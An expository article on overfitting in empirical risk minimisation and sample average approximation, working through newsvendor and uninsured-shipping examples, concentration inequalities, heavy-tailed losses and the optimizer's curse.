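# Overfitting from finite samples: why empirical risk minimisation can choose decisions that do worse than the data suggest

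## What does empirical risk minimisation do, and what counts as failure?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a method for choosing from a set of candidate decisions by calculating the average loss each would have produced on past observations and picking the one with the lowest. Many machine learning models are trained this way. Operations researchers apply the same rule to stock levels, portfolios and production plans, usually under the name sample average approximation (SAA).

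Because the record is finite, a different month of observations would have produced slightly different averages, and perhaps a different decision would have had the best one. The decision with the best average on any one record tends to do worse afterwards than it did on that record. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. Other communities call the same effect the optimizer's curse, the error-maximisation effect or optimisation bias (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

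A decision chosen by empirical risk minimisation can fail in two ways. It can do worse than the data suggested, or it can do worse than another available decision. People often confuse these two failures, but much of the theory depends on distinguishing them.

### Decisions, losses and samples

Write *x* for a decision and *Z* for the uncertain thing it will meet: tomorrow's demand, next month's returns, a new patient. The loss ℓ(*x*, *Z*) is what the decision costs if *Z* happens. *Z* follows some probability distribution, and the average loss over that distribution is the expected loss, L(*x*) = E[ℓ(*x*, *Z*)]. This is the number worth minimising, and the decision-maker cannot compute it, because the distribution is unknown. What the decision-maker has is a sample of *n* independent draws z₁, …, zₙ from it, which gives the empirical loss:

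Lₙ(*x*) = (1/n) [ℓ(*x*, z₁) + … + ℓ(*x*, zₙ)]

ERM returns the candidate with the smallest Lₙ, denoted x̂. A decision-maker with full knowledge would pick the candidate with the smallest L, denoted x₀. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) points out that replacing the expectation with the sample average is called SAA in decision-making and ERM in machine learning.

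The newsvendor problem is about the simplest case that still shows everything. A retailer orders *x* units before knowing demand *D*. Every unsold unit costs *h* and every unit of unmet demand costs *b*, so

ℓ(*x*, *D*) = b(*D* − *x*)⁺ + h(*x* − *D*)⁺

where the raised plus sign means "this amount if it is positive, otherwise zero". Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, set out the solution. A retailer who knew the distribution would order the smallest *x* for which demand stays at or below *x* with probability at least q = b/(b + h). If a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover unit, q is 0.75, and the right order covers demand on three days out of four. SAA does the same thing with the records: sort the *n* past demands and order the one in position qn, rounding up. The order is therefore itself one of the past demands, which makes it easy to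 see how much it owes to luck.

The other running case is a two-class classifier. Each data point is an input with a label, and the label belongs to the rarer class with probability *p*, the minority share. A sample of *n* points holds about *np* of them, so 10,000 records with a minority share of 1% contain roughly 100 examples of the class that people often care about most. The decision here is a rule that guesses the label from the input. Its loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, which makes the expected loss the probability of an error on a new input. Such a rule usually has some number *d* of adjustable parameters, for instance the coefficients of a linear rule or the weights of a neural network, and choosing the rule means choosing those *d* numbers. (The newsvendor has *d* = 1.)

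The number of errors is hard to optimise directly, so training often uses a smoother loss. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives the common one, cross-entropy. The rule outputs a probability *f* that the label is 1, and the loss is −log *f* if the label is 1 and −log(1 − *f*) if it is 0. A confident wrong answer therefore produces a very large loss.

### Four numbers

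Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, with b = 3 and h = 1. The expected cost of ordering *x* is [3(100 − *x*)² + *x*²]/200. The best order is 75, at an expected cost of 37.5 a day. The retailer doesn't know the demand distribution and has only five past demands: 15, 30, 40, 60 and 85. Since 0.75 × 5 is 3.75, SAA orders the fourth smallest, 60.

| | Empirical loss (average over the five days) | Expected loss |
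|---|---|---|
| Chosen order, 60 | 34 | 42 |
| Best order, 75 | 37 | 37.5 |

Two inequalities in this table hold for every sample and every problem. The chosen decision x̂ does at least as well as the best decision x₀ in the empirical column, Lₙ(x̂) ≤ Lₙ(x₀), because ERM minimises Lₙ. Since x₀ minimises L, we also have L(x₀) ≤ L(x̂) in the expected column. Within a row, Lₙ can be above or below L for a single sample.

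On average over samples, though, the rows have an order too. For any decision fixed before the data arrive, the empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states. The best order is fixed in this sense (75 is the best order whatever the sample), so its empirical loss averages exactly L(x₀). The chosen order's empirical loss is never above that of the best order, and therefore

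E[Lₙ(x̂)] ≤ L(x₀) ≤ E[L(x̂)].

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, use Jensen's inequality (the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages) to show that the minimised sample cost is, on average, no higher than the true cost of the chosen decision. With uniform demand and five observations, a retailer who takes the sample at face value expects, on average, to pay 30 a day but ends up paying about 45.2. The best possible decision would cost 37.5.

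The **generalisation gap**, L(x̂) − Lₙ(x̂), is the amount by which the chosen decision's expected loss exceeds its average loss on the sample. The **excess loss**, L(x̂) − L(x₀), is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate. In the table the gap is 8 and the excess loss is 4.5; averaged over all samples of five, they are about 15.2 and 7.7. The chain of inequalities also implies that the average gap is never smaller than the average excess loss, which is useful because nobody knows L(x₀) in practice. *Mixed-model Sequencing with Stochastic Failures* (2023), on the order of cars on an assembly line, uses the same inequality to get an upper bound on how far a candidate plan falls short of the best one.

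The literature uses these terms inconsistently. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that some people call the generalisation gap "excess risk", which is van der Laan's name for L(x̂) − L(x₀). Operations researchers tend to call the excess loss "regret", and sometimes divide it by the best achievable cost. Besbes and Mouchtaki use this ratio. With q = 0.9, they find that SAA needs 21 past demands to keep its average excess within 25% of the best achievable cost under any demand distribution, and 210 to keep it within 5%.

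Excess loss also depends on the set of candidates. If the only classifiers available are "always predict common" and "always predict rare", ERM will nearly always pick the better one and have an excess loss of zero, but the chosen classifier will still miss every rare case. More data will not fix this, because the fault is in the set of candidates.

### Excess loss comes from two estimation errors

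To see how sampling luck turns into a bad choice, take the excess loss and add and subtract the two empirical losses:

L(x̂) − L(x₀) = [L(x̂) − Lₙ(x̂)] + [Lₙ(x̂) − Lₙ(x₀)] + [Lₙ(x₀) − L(x₀)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the lowest empirical loss. Dropping it leaves an upper bound:

L(x̂) − L(x₀) ≤ [L(x̂) − Lₙ(x̂)] + [Lₙ(x₀) − L(x₀)]

So the excess loss is at most the amount by which the sample underestimates the chosen decision's loss plus the amount by which it overestimates the best decision's loss. If both estimates are within ε of the truth, the excess loss is at most 2ε. In the retailer's case, the three brackets are 8, −3 and −0.5, which add up to the true excess of 4.5. The bound is 7.5.

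van der Laan calls this the basic inequality and starts every analysis of ERM from it. The two errors in it are not equally hard to control. The error on x₀ is the error of an ordinary average, since x₀ has nothing to do with the sample. The error on x̂ is harder, because the same data that picked x̂ are now estimating its loss, and they picked it for looking cheap. No one can say beforehand which candidate will win. The usual way round this is to ask that the empirical losses of all the candidates be close to their expected losses at the same time, a property with the name uniform convergence; how much data that takes depends on how rich the set of candidates is.

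An error shared by every decision also cancels in the bound. If five quiet days make every order look 10 cheaper than it is, the 10 appears with a plus sign in one bracket and a minus sign in the other. The ranking of the orders doesn't change, so empirical risk minimisation still chooses the same one.

### Disappointing decisions and bad ones

A classifier can have a large generalisation gap without being a bad choice. For example, a classifier that memorises returns the recorded label for any input it has seen and "common" for everything else. If inputs never repeat exactly, its empirical loss is 0 and its expected loss is *p*, so the generalisation gap is *p*.

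Whether that is a bad choice depends on how the labels relate to the inputs. If they are unrelated, no rule can beat "always common", which also errs with probability *p*. The memoriser's excess loss is then zero, even though its expected loss is *p* and its empirical loss is 0. Now suppose instead that a point is rare exactly when some measurement passes a threshold, and that the candidates include threshold rules. The right threshold has an expected loss of 0, so the memoriser's excess loss is *p*, although its empirical loss and its gap are the same as before. ERM does not favour the threshold over the memoriser, because both have an empirical loss of 0.

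*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an example in which the chosen option does worse on average than its estimate, even though no choice could be wrong. Three options have the same true value, and their estimates are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the best estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average.

The empirical cost can also be higher than the true expected cost. If the retailer observes demands of 5, 10, 15, 95 and 100, the SAA order is 95, with an empirical cost of 54 a day. The true expected cost of that order is 45.5 a day, which is lower than the empirical cost but still 8 a day more than necessary.

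Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, accordingly judge a method separately on the expected loss of its decision and on its out-of-sample disappointment, which is the probability that this loss exceeds the method's estimate. They also point out that adding a constant to every estimated cost leaves the decision unchanged. Cost estimates can therefore become more accurate without improving the decision. For example, adding 8 to each of the retailer's estimates in the table makes the estimate for the chosen order exactly right, at 42, but the order is still 60 and the excess loss is still 4.5.

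Whether the excess loss or the gap matters more depends on how the retailer uses the estimate. If the retailer has to order something anyway, only the excess loss does harm. If the retailer also uses the estimate to set a budget or decide whether to open the shop, the gap does harm too. Definitions of overfitting in machine learning are often based only on the gap; *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025), for example, uses the word for any case in which the gap becomes large. By that definition, the memoriser overfits even when the labels are pure noise and no other choice would do better.

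Expected excess loss misses a further kind of failure because it averages over samples. Suppose demand is either 0 or 1, with probabilities that make ordering 0 and ordering 1 equally good on average. The excess loss is then zero whatever the retailer does. But the order SAA picks still depends on whether the share of zeros in the sample falls just above or just below the tipping point, and the two remain about equally likely however large *n* grows. This doesn't matter to a retailer who cares only about average cost. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026) considers a retailer who cares about conditional value at risk, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes, and who counts the randomness of the sample as part of the risk. For that retailer, the randomness in SAA's order adds a penalty that tends to a positive constant, so SAA falls short of the ideal even with unlimited data. *How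 Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) treats the same penalty for general losses, under the name sample-risk premium.

### Three sources of overfitting

So far, every observation has been a clean draw from the distribution on which the decision will be evaluated. Bennouna and Van Parys identify three reasons a decision can look better on the data than it is, and only one of them, the finite size of the sample, applies to such data.

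Statistical error, as they call it, arises because a finite sample differs from the distribution it is drawn from, so the empirical loss of each decision varies from sample to sample. Measurement noise makes each record slightly wrong, as when a shop rounds its demand to the nearest ten. Corruption, which they call misspecification, leaves most records intact but makes a small fraction uninformative, as when someone types 60 as 600.

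More records of the same quality do not remove noise or corruption. A longer run of rounded demands lets us estimate the distribution of rounded demand more precisely, but the rounding remains. If one entry in a hundred is a typing error, a thousand entries will contain about ten errors and a million about ten thousand. Statistical error, however, shrinks as the sample grows. For any fixed decision with a bounded loss, its typical size is the standard deviation of the loss divided by the square root of the sample size *n*. This is why Bennouna and Van Parys call statistical error perhaps the mildest of the three, and why it does most harm where data are scarce or losses vary widely.

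## How far can the estimated cost of one decision stray?

Suppose the retailer chooses an order of 75 before looking at any sales records, and uses the records only to estimate what that order costs. Because the choice didn't depend on the records, the estimate is an ordinary average, and only an unlucky sample can make it wrong.

### The standard error

The loss of the fixed decision on a single draw, *Y*, has mean L, the expected loss, and standard deviation σ. The empirical loss Lₙ is the average of *n* independent copies of *Y*. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the *n* losses has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this variance, σ/√n, is the standard error, which is the root-mean-square distance between the empirical loss and the expected loss.

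With demand spread evenly between 0 and 100, the loss from ordering 75 is spread evenly between 0 and 75, so σ is 75/√12, or about 21.7. The expected loss is 37.5, and estimating it from five days of records gives a standard error of 9.7. Using five hundred days reduces the standard error to 0.97, since cutting it tenfold always takes a hundred times as much data.

Sending small shipments uninsured, by contrast, leads to rare but large losses. Each shipment costs 1,000 with probability 0.002 and otherwise nothing, so the expected loss is 2. The variance is 1,000² × 0.002 × 0.998 = 1,996, so the standard deviation σ is about 44.7. With *n* = 500, the standard error of the estimated loss is about 2.0, as large as the expected loss.

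A record of 500 shipments contains one loss on average, and each loss in it adds 2 to the estimate. The possible records look like this:

| Losses among 500 shipments | Probability | Estimated cost | Standard error estimated from the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 6 or more | 3.5 or more |

The probability in the first row is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, so more than a third of the time a shipper with 500 accurate, independent records would conclude that going uninsured costs nothing.

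### What the central limit theorem adds

A standard error gives the typical size of the error but not the chance of an error of a given size. People usually estimate that chance with the central limit theorem. As *n* grows, the distribution of (Lₙ − L)/(σ/√n) approaches the standard normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual losses, provided σ is finite. A standard normal variable falls below −1.645 5% of the time, so in a large sample the average understates the expected loss by more than 1.645 standard errors about 5% of the time. For the order of 75 and 500 days of data, that margin is 1.6.

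The theorem describes a limit, and Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) point out in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that it guarantees nothing at any particular sample size. The Berry–Esseen theorem does provide such a guarantee. In the form they use, the error in a probability read off the normal curve is at most ρ/(2σ³√n), where ρ is the average cubed distance of a loss from its mean. At *n* = 500 this bound is 0.03 for the order of 75, but 0.5 for the uninsured shipments, which is too large to be useful. The normal curve is in fact a poor fit for the shipments, since it gives a 16% chance of a negative estimated cost, which is impossible.

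The approximation can be slow to become accurate even when losses are less extreme than this. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) gives the example of a lognormal variable (one whose logarithm is normal), for which the distribution of the average of 80 draws is still visibly lopsided.

### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Concentration inequalities hold at every *n*, not just in the limit, but they require some outside knowledge about the loss. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states the two standard ones for losses between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and B, the margins need rescaling.

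Hoeffding's inequality needs only independence and the range B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L − Lₙ ≤ B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Bernstein's inequality, which they derive from Bennett's and call by that name, needs the variance as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L − Lₙ ≤ √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + B ln(1/δ) / (3n).

For a one-sided 95% margin, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. For the shipments, with B = 1,000 and *n* = 500, Hoeffding's margin is 54.7 and Bernstein's is 4.9 + 2.0 = 6.9.

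Hoeffding's margin is 55 and Bernstein's is 7 because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so its margin has to cover the largest standard deviation that range permits. A loss between 0 and B can have a standard deviation as large as B/2, which happens when it is 0 or B with equal probability. Substituting σ = B/2 into the first term of Bernstein's inequality gives exactly Hoeffding's margin. Here B/2 is 500, but the shipments have a standard deviation of 44.7. Reducing the margin to 2, the size of the cost itself, takes about 374,000 shipments with Hoeffding's inequality and about 3,900 with Bernstein's.

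The second term in Bernstein's inequality allows for a rare, very large loss. It shrinks like 1/n, so it matters mostly in small samples. Maurer and Pontil observe that when a decision's loss hardly varies, the whole margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/n.

The inequalities behind the two margins have to hold for every loss with the same range, or the same range and variance, including losses much less favourable than this one. Neither margin is therefore a forecast of what will happen to the shipper. The estimated cost can't go below zero, so it can't understate a true cost of 2 by more than 2, but the shipper would need to know the true cost to use that limit.

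Chebyshev's inequality requires the variance but not the range, and puts the error within σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For the shipments at 95% confidence, that margin is 8.9, not much worse than Bernstein's. At 99.9%, Bernstein's margin grows to 12 and Chebyshev's to 63, because Bernstein's depends on the logarithm of 1/δ and Chebyshev's on its square root. Lugosi and Mendelson report that, for the plain average, Chebyshev's margin is essentially the best available if one knows only that the variance is finite. Very high confidence in each decision's estimate becomes necessary when a guarantee has to cover thousands of candidates together.

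### When the record contains no loss

In practice the shipper does not know σ. The usual remedy is to estimate it from the same record and still use the normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models' scores on sets of test questions, on the grounds that the central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance when the number of questions is large.

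The estimated standard error can be badly wrong for the shipments. If no loss occurred, all 500 recorded costs are zero, so the estimated cost and its estimated standard error are both zero. The upper limit meant to hold 95% of the time (the estimate plus 1.645 estimated standard errors) falls below the true cost in exactly these samples, so it holds 63% of the time. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling 500 zeros gives 500 zeros. More generally, the last column of the table rises and falls with the estimate, so the records that make the decision look cheapest also make the estimate look most precise.

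Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make the same criticism of error bars on test scores, which have zero width when a model answers every question correctly. They also simulated milder cases by drawing a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, generating sets of right and wrong answers from it, and counting how often the interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is modest, and they do not object to the method when there are thousands of questions. The rare-loss case is worse because the interval's accuracy depends on the number of losses, which is about one, rather than on the 500 shipments.

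Better limits exist for a record of 500 zeros. Maurer and Pontil prove an "empirical Bernstein" bound, which replaces the true variance with the sample variance and pays for this with a larger range term:

L − Lₙ ≤ √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Vₙ is the sample variance. When Vₙ is zero the second term remains, and it puts the shipper's upper limit at about 17. Some of that is slack in the proof. The 2 inside the logarithm comes from splitting the 5% chance of failure evenly between the mean and the variance, and *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that the even split alone lengthens the interval by about 11% in large samples. A shipper who also knows that each cost is either 0 or 1,000 can do better with the Clopper–Pearson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues examine. If the chance of a loss were above 0.6%,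 a run of 500 shipments without one would have a probability below 5%. That puts the limit at about 6.

Both limits depend on the figure of 1,000, which the shipper must get from a source other than the record. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) make the same point in *From Data to Decisions* about methods that consider only outcomes already seen, noting that a finite sample can miss possible outcomes.

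No estimator can avoid this problem. Suppose a mirror-image of the uninsured shipments *earns* 1,000 with probability 0.002, so that its expected loss is −2. Each decision produces a record of 500 zeros 37% of the time. Whatever number an estimator returns for that record, it is off by at least 2 for one of the two decisions. Lugosi and Mendelson use this pair, with the probability chosen to suit *n* and δ, to prove that no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than about σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with standard deviation σ.

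### Why skewed losses usually look cheaper than they are

The average cost over the recorded shipments is an unbiased estimate, as it is for any fixed decision. But with 100 shipments it is too low 82% of the time, because that is how often the record contains no loss and the estimate is 0. A single loss raises the estimate to 10, five times the true cost. These overestimates are less frequent but larger, so they balance the underestimates on average.

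The same happens, to a lesser degree, with any loss that has a long tail of large values. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates how often a single draw is better than the mean. For lognormal losses, the share is 69% when the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1, and 84% when the standard deviation is 2. Under the power law behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, the share is over 90%.

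Averaging reduces the lopsidedness, but more data do not make understatement rare. Van Parys and colleagues show this in their Example 2, where a decision's cost equals a random outcome with finitely many possible values, and the sample mean estimates its expected cost. By the central limit theorem, the error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, so the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the estimate tends to one half as the sample size n grows.

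This describes how often the average is too low, but not by how much. With 50,000 shipments the estimate is still too low about 49% of the time, but the standard error has fallen to 0.2. An error of that size doesn't matter to a shipper who wants a rough budget, but a shipper who has promised that costs will not exceed the estimate will break the promise about half the time. Adding 0.5 to the average would bring that chance below 1% here. *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2021) shows that some positive amount must be added if the probability of understatement is to vanish as data accumulate. How large that amount should be, and whether adding it improves the decision, are questions about robust estimators.

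### Infinite variance

Some losses have a finite mean but infinite variance. This happens, for example, when the chance that a loss exceeds *u* falls off like *u* to the power −α, with α between 1 and 2. Large losses are then rare enough for the mean to be finite, but not rare enough for the variance to be. The standard error is infinite, and neither the usual central limit theorem nor the margins of Bernstein and Chebyshev apply. The standard deviation calculated from the record is still finite, so the problem is easy to miss.

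The average still converges to the expected loss, but more slowly. Its typical error shrinks like *n* to the power −(α − 1)/α. With α = 1.5 that is one over the cube root of *n*, so halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four. With α = 1.15, roughly the 80/20 law, it takes about 200 times. Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound, so no other estimator can improve the rate across all such distributions. The plain average also has a weaker guarantee against large errors. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, bound its chance of a large error by a power of the error's size, whereas better estimators achieve an exponential bound. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) claims that the sample mean cannot properly estimate the true mean of any very thick one-tailed distribution. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the average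 does converge, but it is fair practical advice when each halving of the error takes 200 times the data.

When costs have a tail of this kind, the limiting distribution of the error is lopsided, and the share of samples that understate the cost tends to 1/α, which is higher than the one-half in Example 2. That share is two thirds for α = 1.5 and 87% for α = 1.15.

These understatements are frequent, but their size is limited if costs can't be negative. The average can then fall far below the mean only if nearly every draw is low, and the probability of that falls exponentially with *n*. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) proves an explicit bound of this kind without assuming a finite variance. The exponential decline can still be slow. The probability that the uninsured shipments have no recorded loss is 0.37 at *n* = 500 and 0.02 at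 *n* = 2,000.

The protection disappears when gains have the long tail. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, study non-negative revenues with a power-law tail, where one extraordinary windfall is enough to raise the average and make a venture look far better than it is. With *n* observations, the chance that the average overstates expected revenue by more than a fixed amount Δ is about *n* times the chance that a single revenue exceeds Δ*n*. For a tail exponent of α = 1.5, quadrupling the data only halves this chance.

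## Why does picking the lowest estimate produce disappointment?

A buyer is choosing between two suppliers, each of which costs 10 on average. The buyer has only an estimate of each cost, equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the buyer chooses the supplier with the lower one. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 8 three times in four, so the lower of the two averages 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9, while the buyer still pays 10 on average.

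Smith and Winkler (2006) use an example of this form in *The Optimizer's Curse*, the paper that named the effect. They argue that the disappointment comes from selecting among the estimates, so checking each estimate for bias will not reveal it.

### The proof

Jensen's inequality, which put the retailer's average empirical loss below the best achievable cost, covers any unbiased estimates V₁, …, Vₖ of the true costs μ₁, …, μₖ of *k* options. The lowest estimate is never above the best option's own estimate, which averages min μ, so

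E[min V] ≤ min μ ≤ E[true cost of the chosen option].

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same argument for values to be maximised. The argument does not require errors to be independent or normally distributed. The first inequality is strict unless the best option has the lowest estimate in practically every sample, so the lowest estimate is too low on average if another option has any real chance of having a lower estimate than the best one.

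Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the disappointment into two parts. They study online experiments in which a firm tries several versions of something and adopts the one with the best average result. For costs, their identity is

If we choose the decision with the lowest estimated cost, our disappointment is the amount by which its true cost exceeds that estimate. We can split this amount into two terms, where "best" means the decision with the lowest true cost: (true cost of chosen − estimate for chosen) = (true cost of best − estimate for chosen) + (true cost of chosen − true cost of best).

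The left side is the generalisation gap. On the right, the first term is how far the winning estimate is below the best achievable loss, and the second is the excess loss. For the retailer with five days of records, the averages are 15.2 = 7.5 + 7.7, so about half of the disappointment comes from ordering the wrong amount. The buyer with two identical suppliers has a disappointment of 1 and an excess loss of zero.

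Several people had noticed the effect before it had a name. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital projects, and takes the phrase "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March (1984), who used it for the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results. Rasmusen (1992) used the same idea to explain why financial officers think that project forecasts are consistently too high, and why managers turn down projects that look profitable to outsiders. If the estimates contain errors, even unbiased ones, the estimate for a project that looks unusually profitable is probably too high by chance. A manager who allows for this may rationally refuse a project with a high profit forecast, because its true profit is likely to be about zero.

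### Disappointment without a bad choice

Smith and Winkler started with their three equally good options, which had independent normal errors and an average disappointment of 0.85. They then moved the true values apart, with the same separation between the best and middle options as between the middle and worst. The table gives their results, all in standard deviations of the estimates. The last column follows from the identity above.

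| Separation | Best option chosen | Average disappointment | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are identical and no choice can be wrong. It falls as the options move apart, because the best option is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. Excess loss rises at first, because choosing the wrong option adds more loss, and then falls, because that mistake becomes rare. It peaks at a separation of about 0.8. A large disappointment is therefore poor evidence of a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) likewise describes the curse as a problem with the over-optimistic estimate rather than the decision.

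The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed an error in their simulation. At a separation of 1, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. They match a different quantity, the average amount by which the winning estimate beats the true value of the *best* option, so they omit the excess loss, which is 0.32 at this separation.

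### More options, more disappointment

The more options there are, the more likely it is that at least one estimate has a large favourable error. A normal error has a 1% chance of being more than 2.33 standard deviations in the favourable direction. With 100 equally good options and independent errors, the chance that at least one error is that favourable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Because the options are equally good, the decision-maker who picks the lowest estimate picks the one with the most favourable error.

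The expected disappointment for *k* such options is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal variables. No simple formula gives it exactly, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 variables. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it for up to a hundred million.

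| Equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | Upper bound √(2 ln *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The upper bound has a short proof. Write M for the largest of the *k* errors and take any positive number *t*. Since exp(tM) is one of the terms exp(tX₁), …, exp(tXₖ), it is at most their sum, and each term averages exp(t²/2). Jensen's inequality then gives

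exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ k exp(t²/2), and so E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2.

Setting *t* to √(2 ln *k*) makes the right side as small as possible and gives the bound. Nothing in this argument uses independence.

The disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles it. Since each standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, about 4.4 times as much data offsets the increase. This slow growth makes it feasible to choose from a large set of candidates.

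The figures apply to normal errors, but estimates for the uninsured shipments, which have an expected cost of 2, don't have normal errors. If a shipper compares ten carriers with this expected cost, each with its own record of 500 shipments, there is a 99% chance that at least one record shows no losses. The lowest estimate is then zero, so the disappointment is 2, and adding more carriers cannot increase it.

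Averaging over many small choices doesn't remove the problem either. Gelman describes a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan. Averaging removes most of the random error, but every winning estimate is biased in the same direction. If the two options are equally good in each of a thousand situations, the plan looks better than it is by 0.56 standard errors per choice.

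Auctions have a close relative of this effect, the winner's curse, in which the selection is among bidders. If several oil companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid highest and win. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, whom Thaler (1988) quotes, pointed out in 1971 that a company may feel fine about having outbid two or three others, but should feel "ill" about having outbid 50. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) repeats some figures from a review of the subject. In experiments, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, whereas groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted. In the 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The experiments are the better evidence, since a large difference between bids shows only that the companies disagreed,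 and the leases might have been worth $900 million. Bidders can also protect themselves by bidding below their estimates. (A further variety arises in policy evaluation, where, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a wrong model can produce the curse too.)

### Errors that move together

The two suppliers' estimates had independent errors. Suppose instead that both depend on one forecast of freight prices, so that both come out at 8 or both at 12. The lower estimate is then 8 half the time and 12 half the time, so it averages 10 and there is no disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in practice, because analysts use common inputs. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may use the same estimate of the oil in the ground.

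If the errors are normal with variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ ≥ 0, each error is the sum of a common part with variance ρ and an independent part with variance 1 − ρ. The common part has mean zero and shifts all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which option has the lowest estimate. For equally good options, the expected disappointment is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so 1,000 options produce about as much disappointment as 12 independent ones.

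Empirical risk minimisation evaluates every candidate on the same sample, so similar decisions have very similar errors. On any given day, the costs of ordering 74 units and 75 units differ by at most 3, and a run of unusual days makes both look cheap or both look expensive. The retailer can choose any order between 0 and 100, which gives infinitely many candidates. If their errors were independent and normal, there would be no limit to how far the lowest estimate could fall below the true cost of the best order. Because similar orders have similar errors, the lowest estimate from five days of records is only 7.5 below that cost on average, which is less than the standard error of 9.7 for the order of 75 alone.

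Errors can still be negatively correlated when every estimate uses the same sample. Ordering nothing costs three times the demand, and ordering 100 costs 100 minus the demand. A sample with unusually high demand therefore makes ordering nothing look too expensive and ordering 100 look too cheap, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −1. Negative correlation makes the disappointment worse. If exactly one of the two suppliers' estimates is always 8, the buyer always expects to pay 8, and the average disappointment is 2 instead of 1.

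### When luck picks the worse decision

So far the selected option has mostly been as good as its rivals, or nearly. It can be much worse when a shipper chooses between a risky option and a safe one. Suppose the choice is between a secure courier, which charges 1 per shipment and never loses anything, and the uninsured shipping described above, which has an expected cost of 2. The courier is the right choice. The shipper knows its cost exactly, but the estimate for uninsured shipping depends on chance.

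With a record of 500 shipments, each loss adds 2 to the estimated cost of uninsured shipping. Even one loss makes the courier look cheaper, but with no losses, uninsured shipping looks free. The probability of no losses is 0.37, so ERM chooses uninsured shipping, the worse decision, 37% of the time. In those cases, the shipper expects to pay 0 but pays 2 on average. The average disappointment over all samples is therefore 0.74, half of which is excess loss.

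With 2,000 shipments, each loss adds only 0.5, and uninsured shipping looks cheaper if there are no losses or one, which has a probability of about 0.09. Two losses produce an exact tie, which the shipper settles in favour of the courier. Quadrupling the data has cut the chance of a mistake to a quarter of what it was, but that chance is still not negligible.

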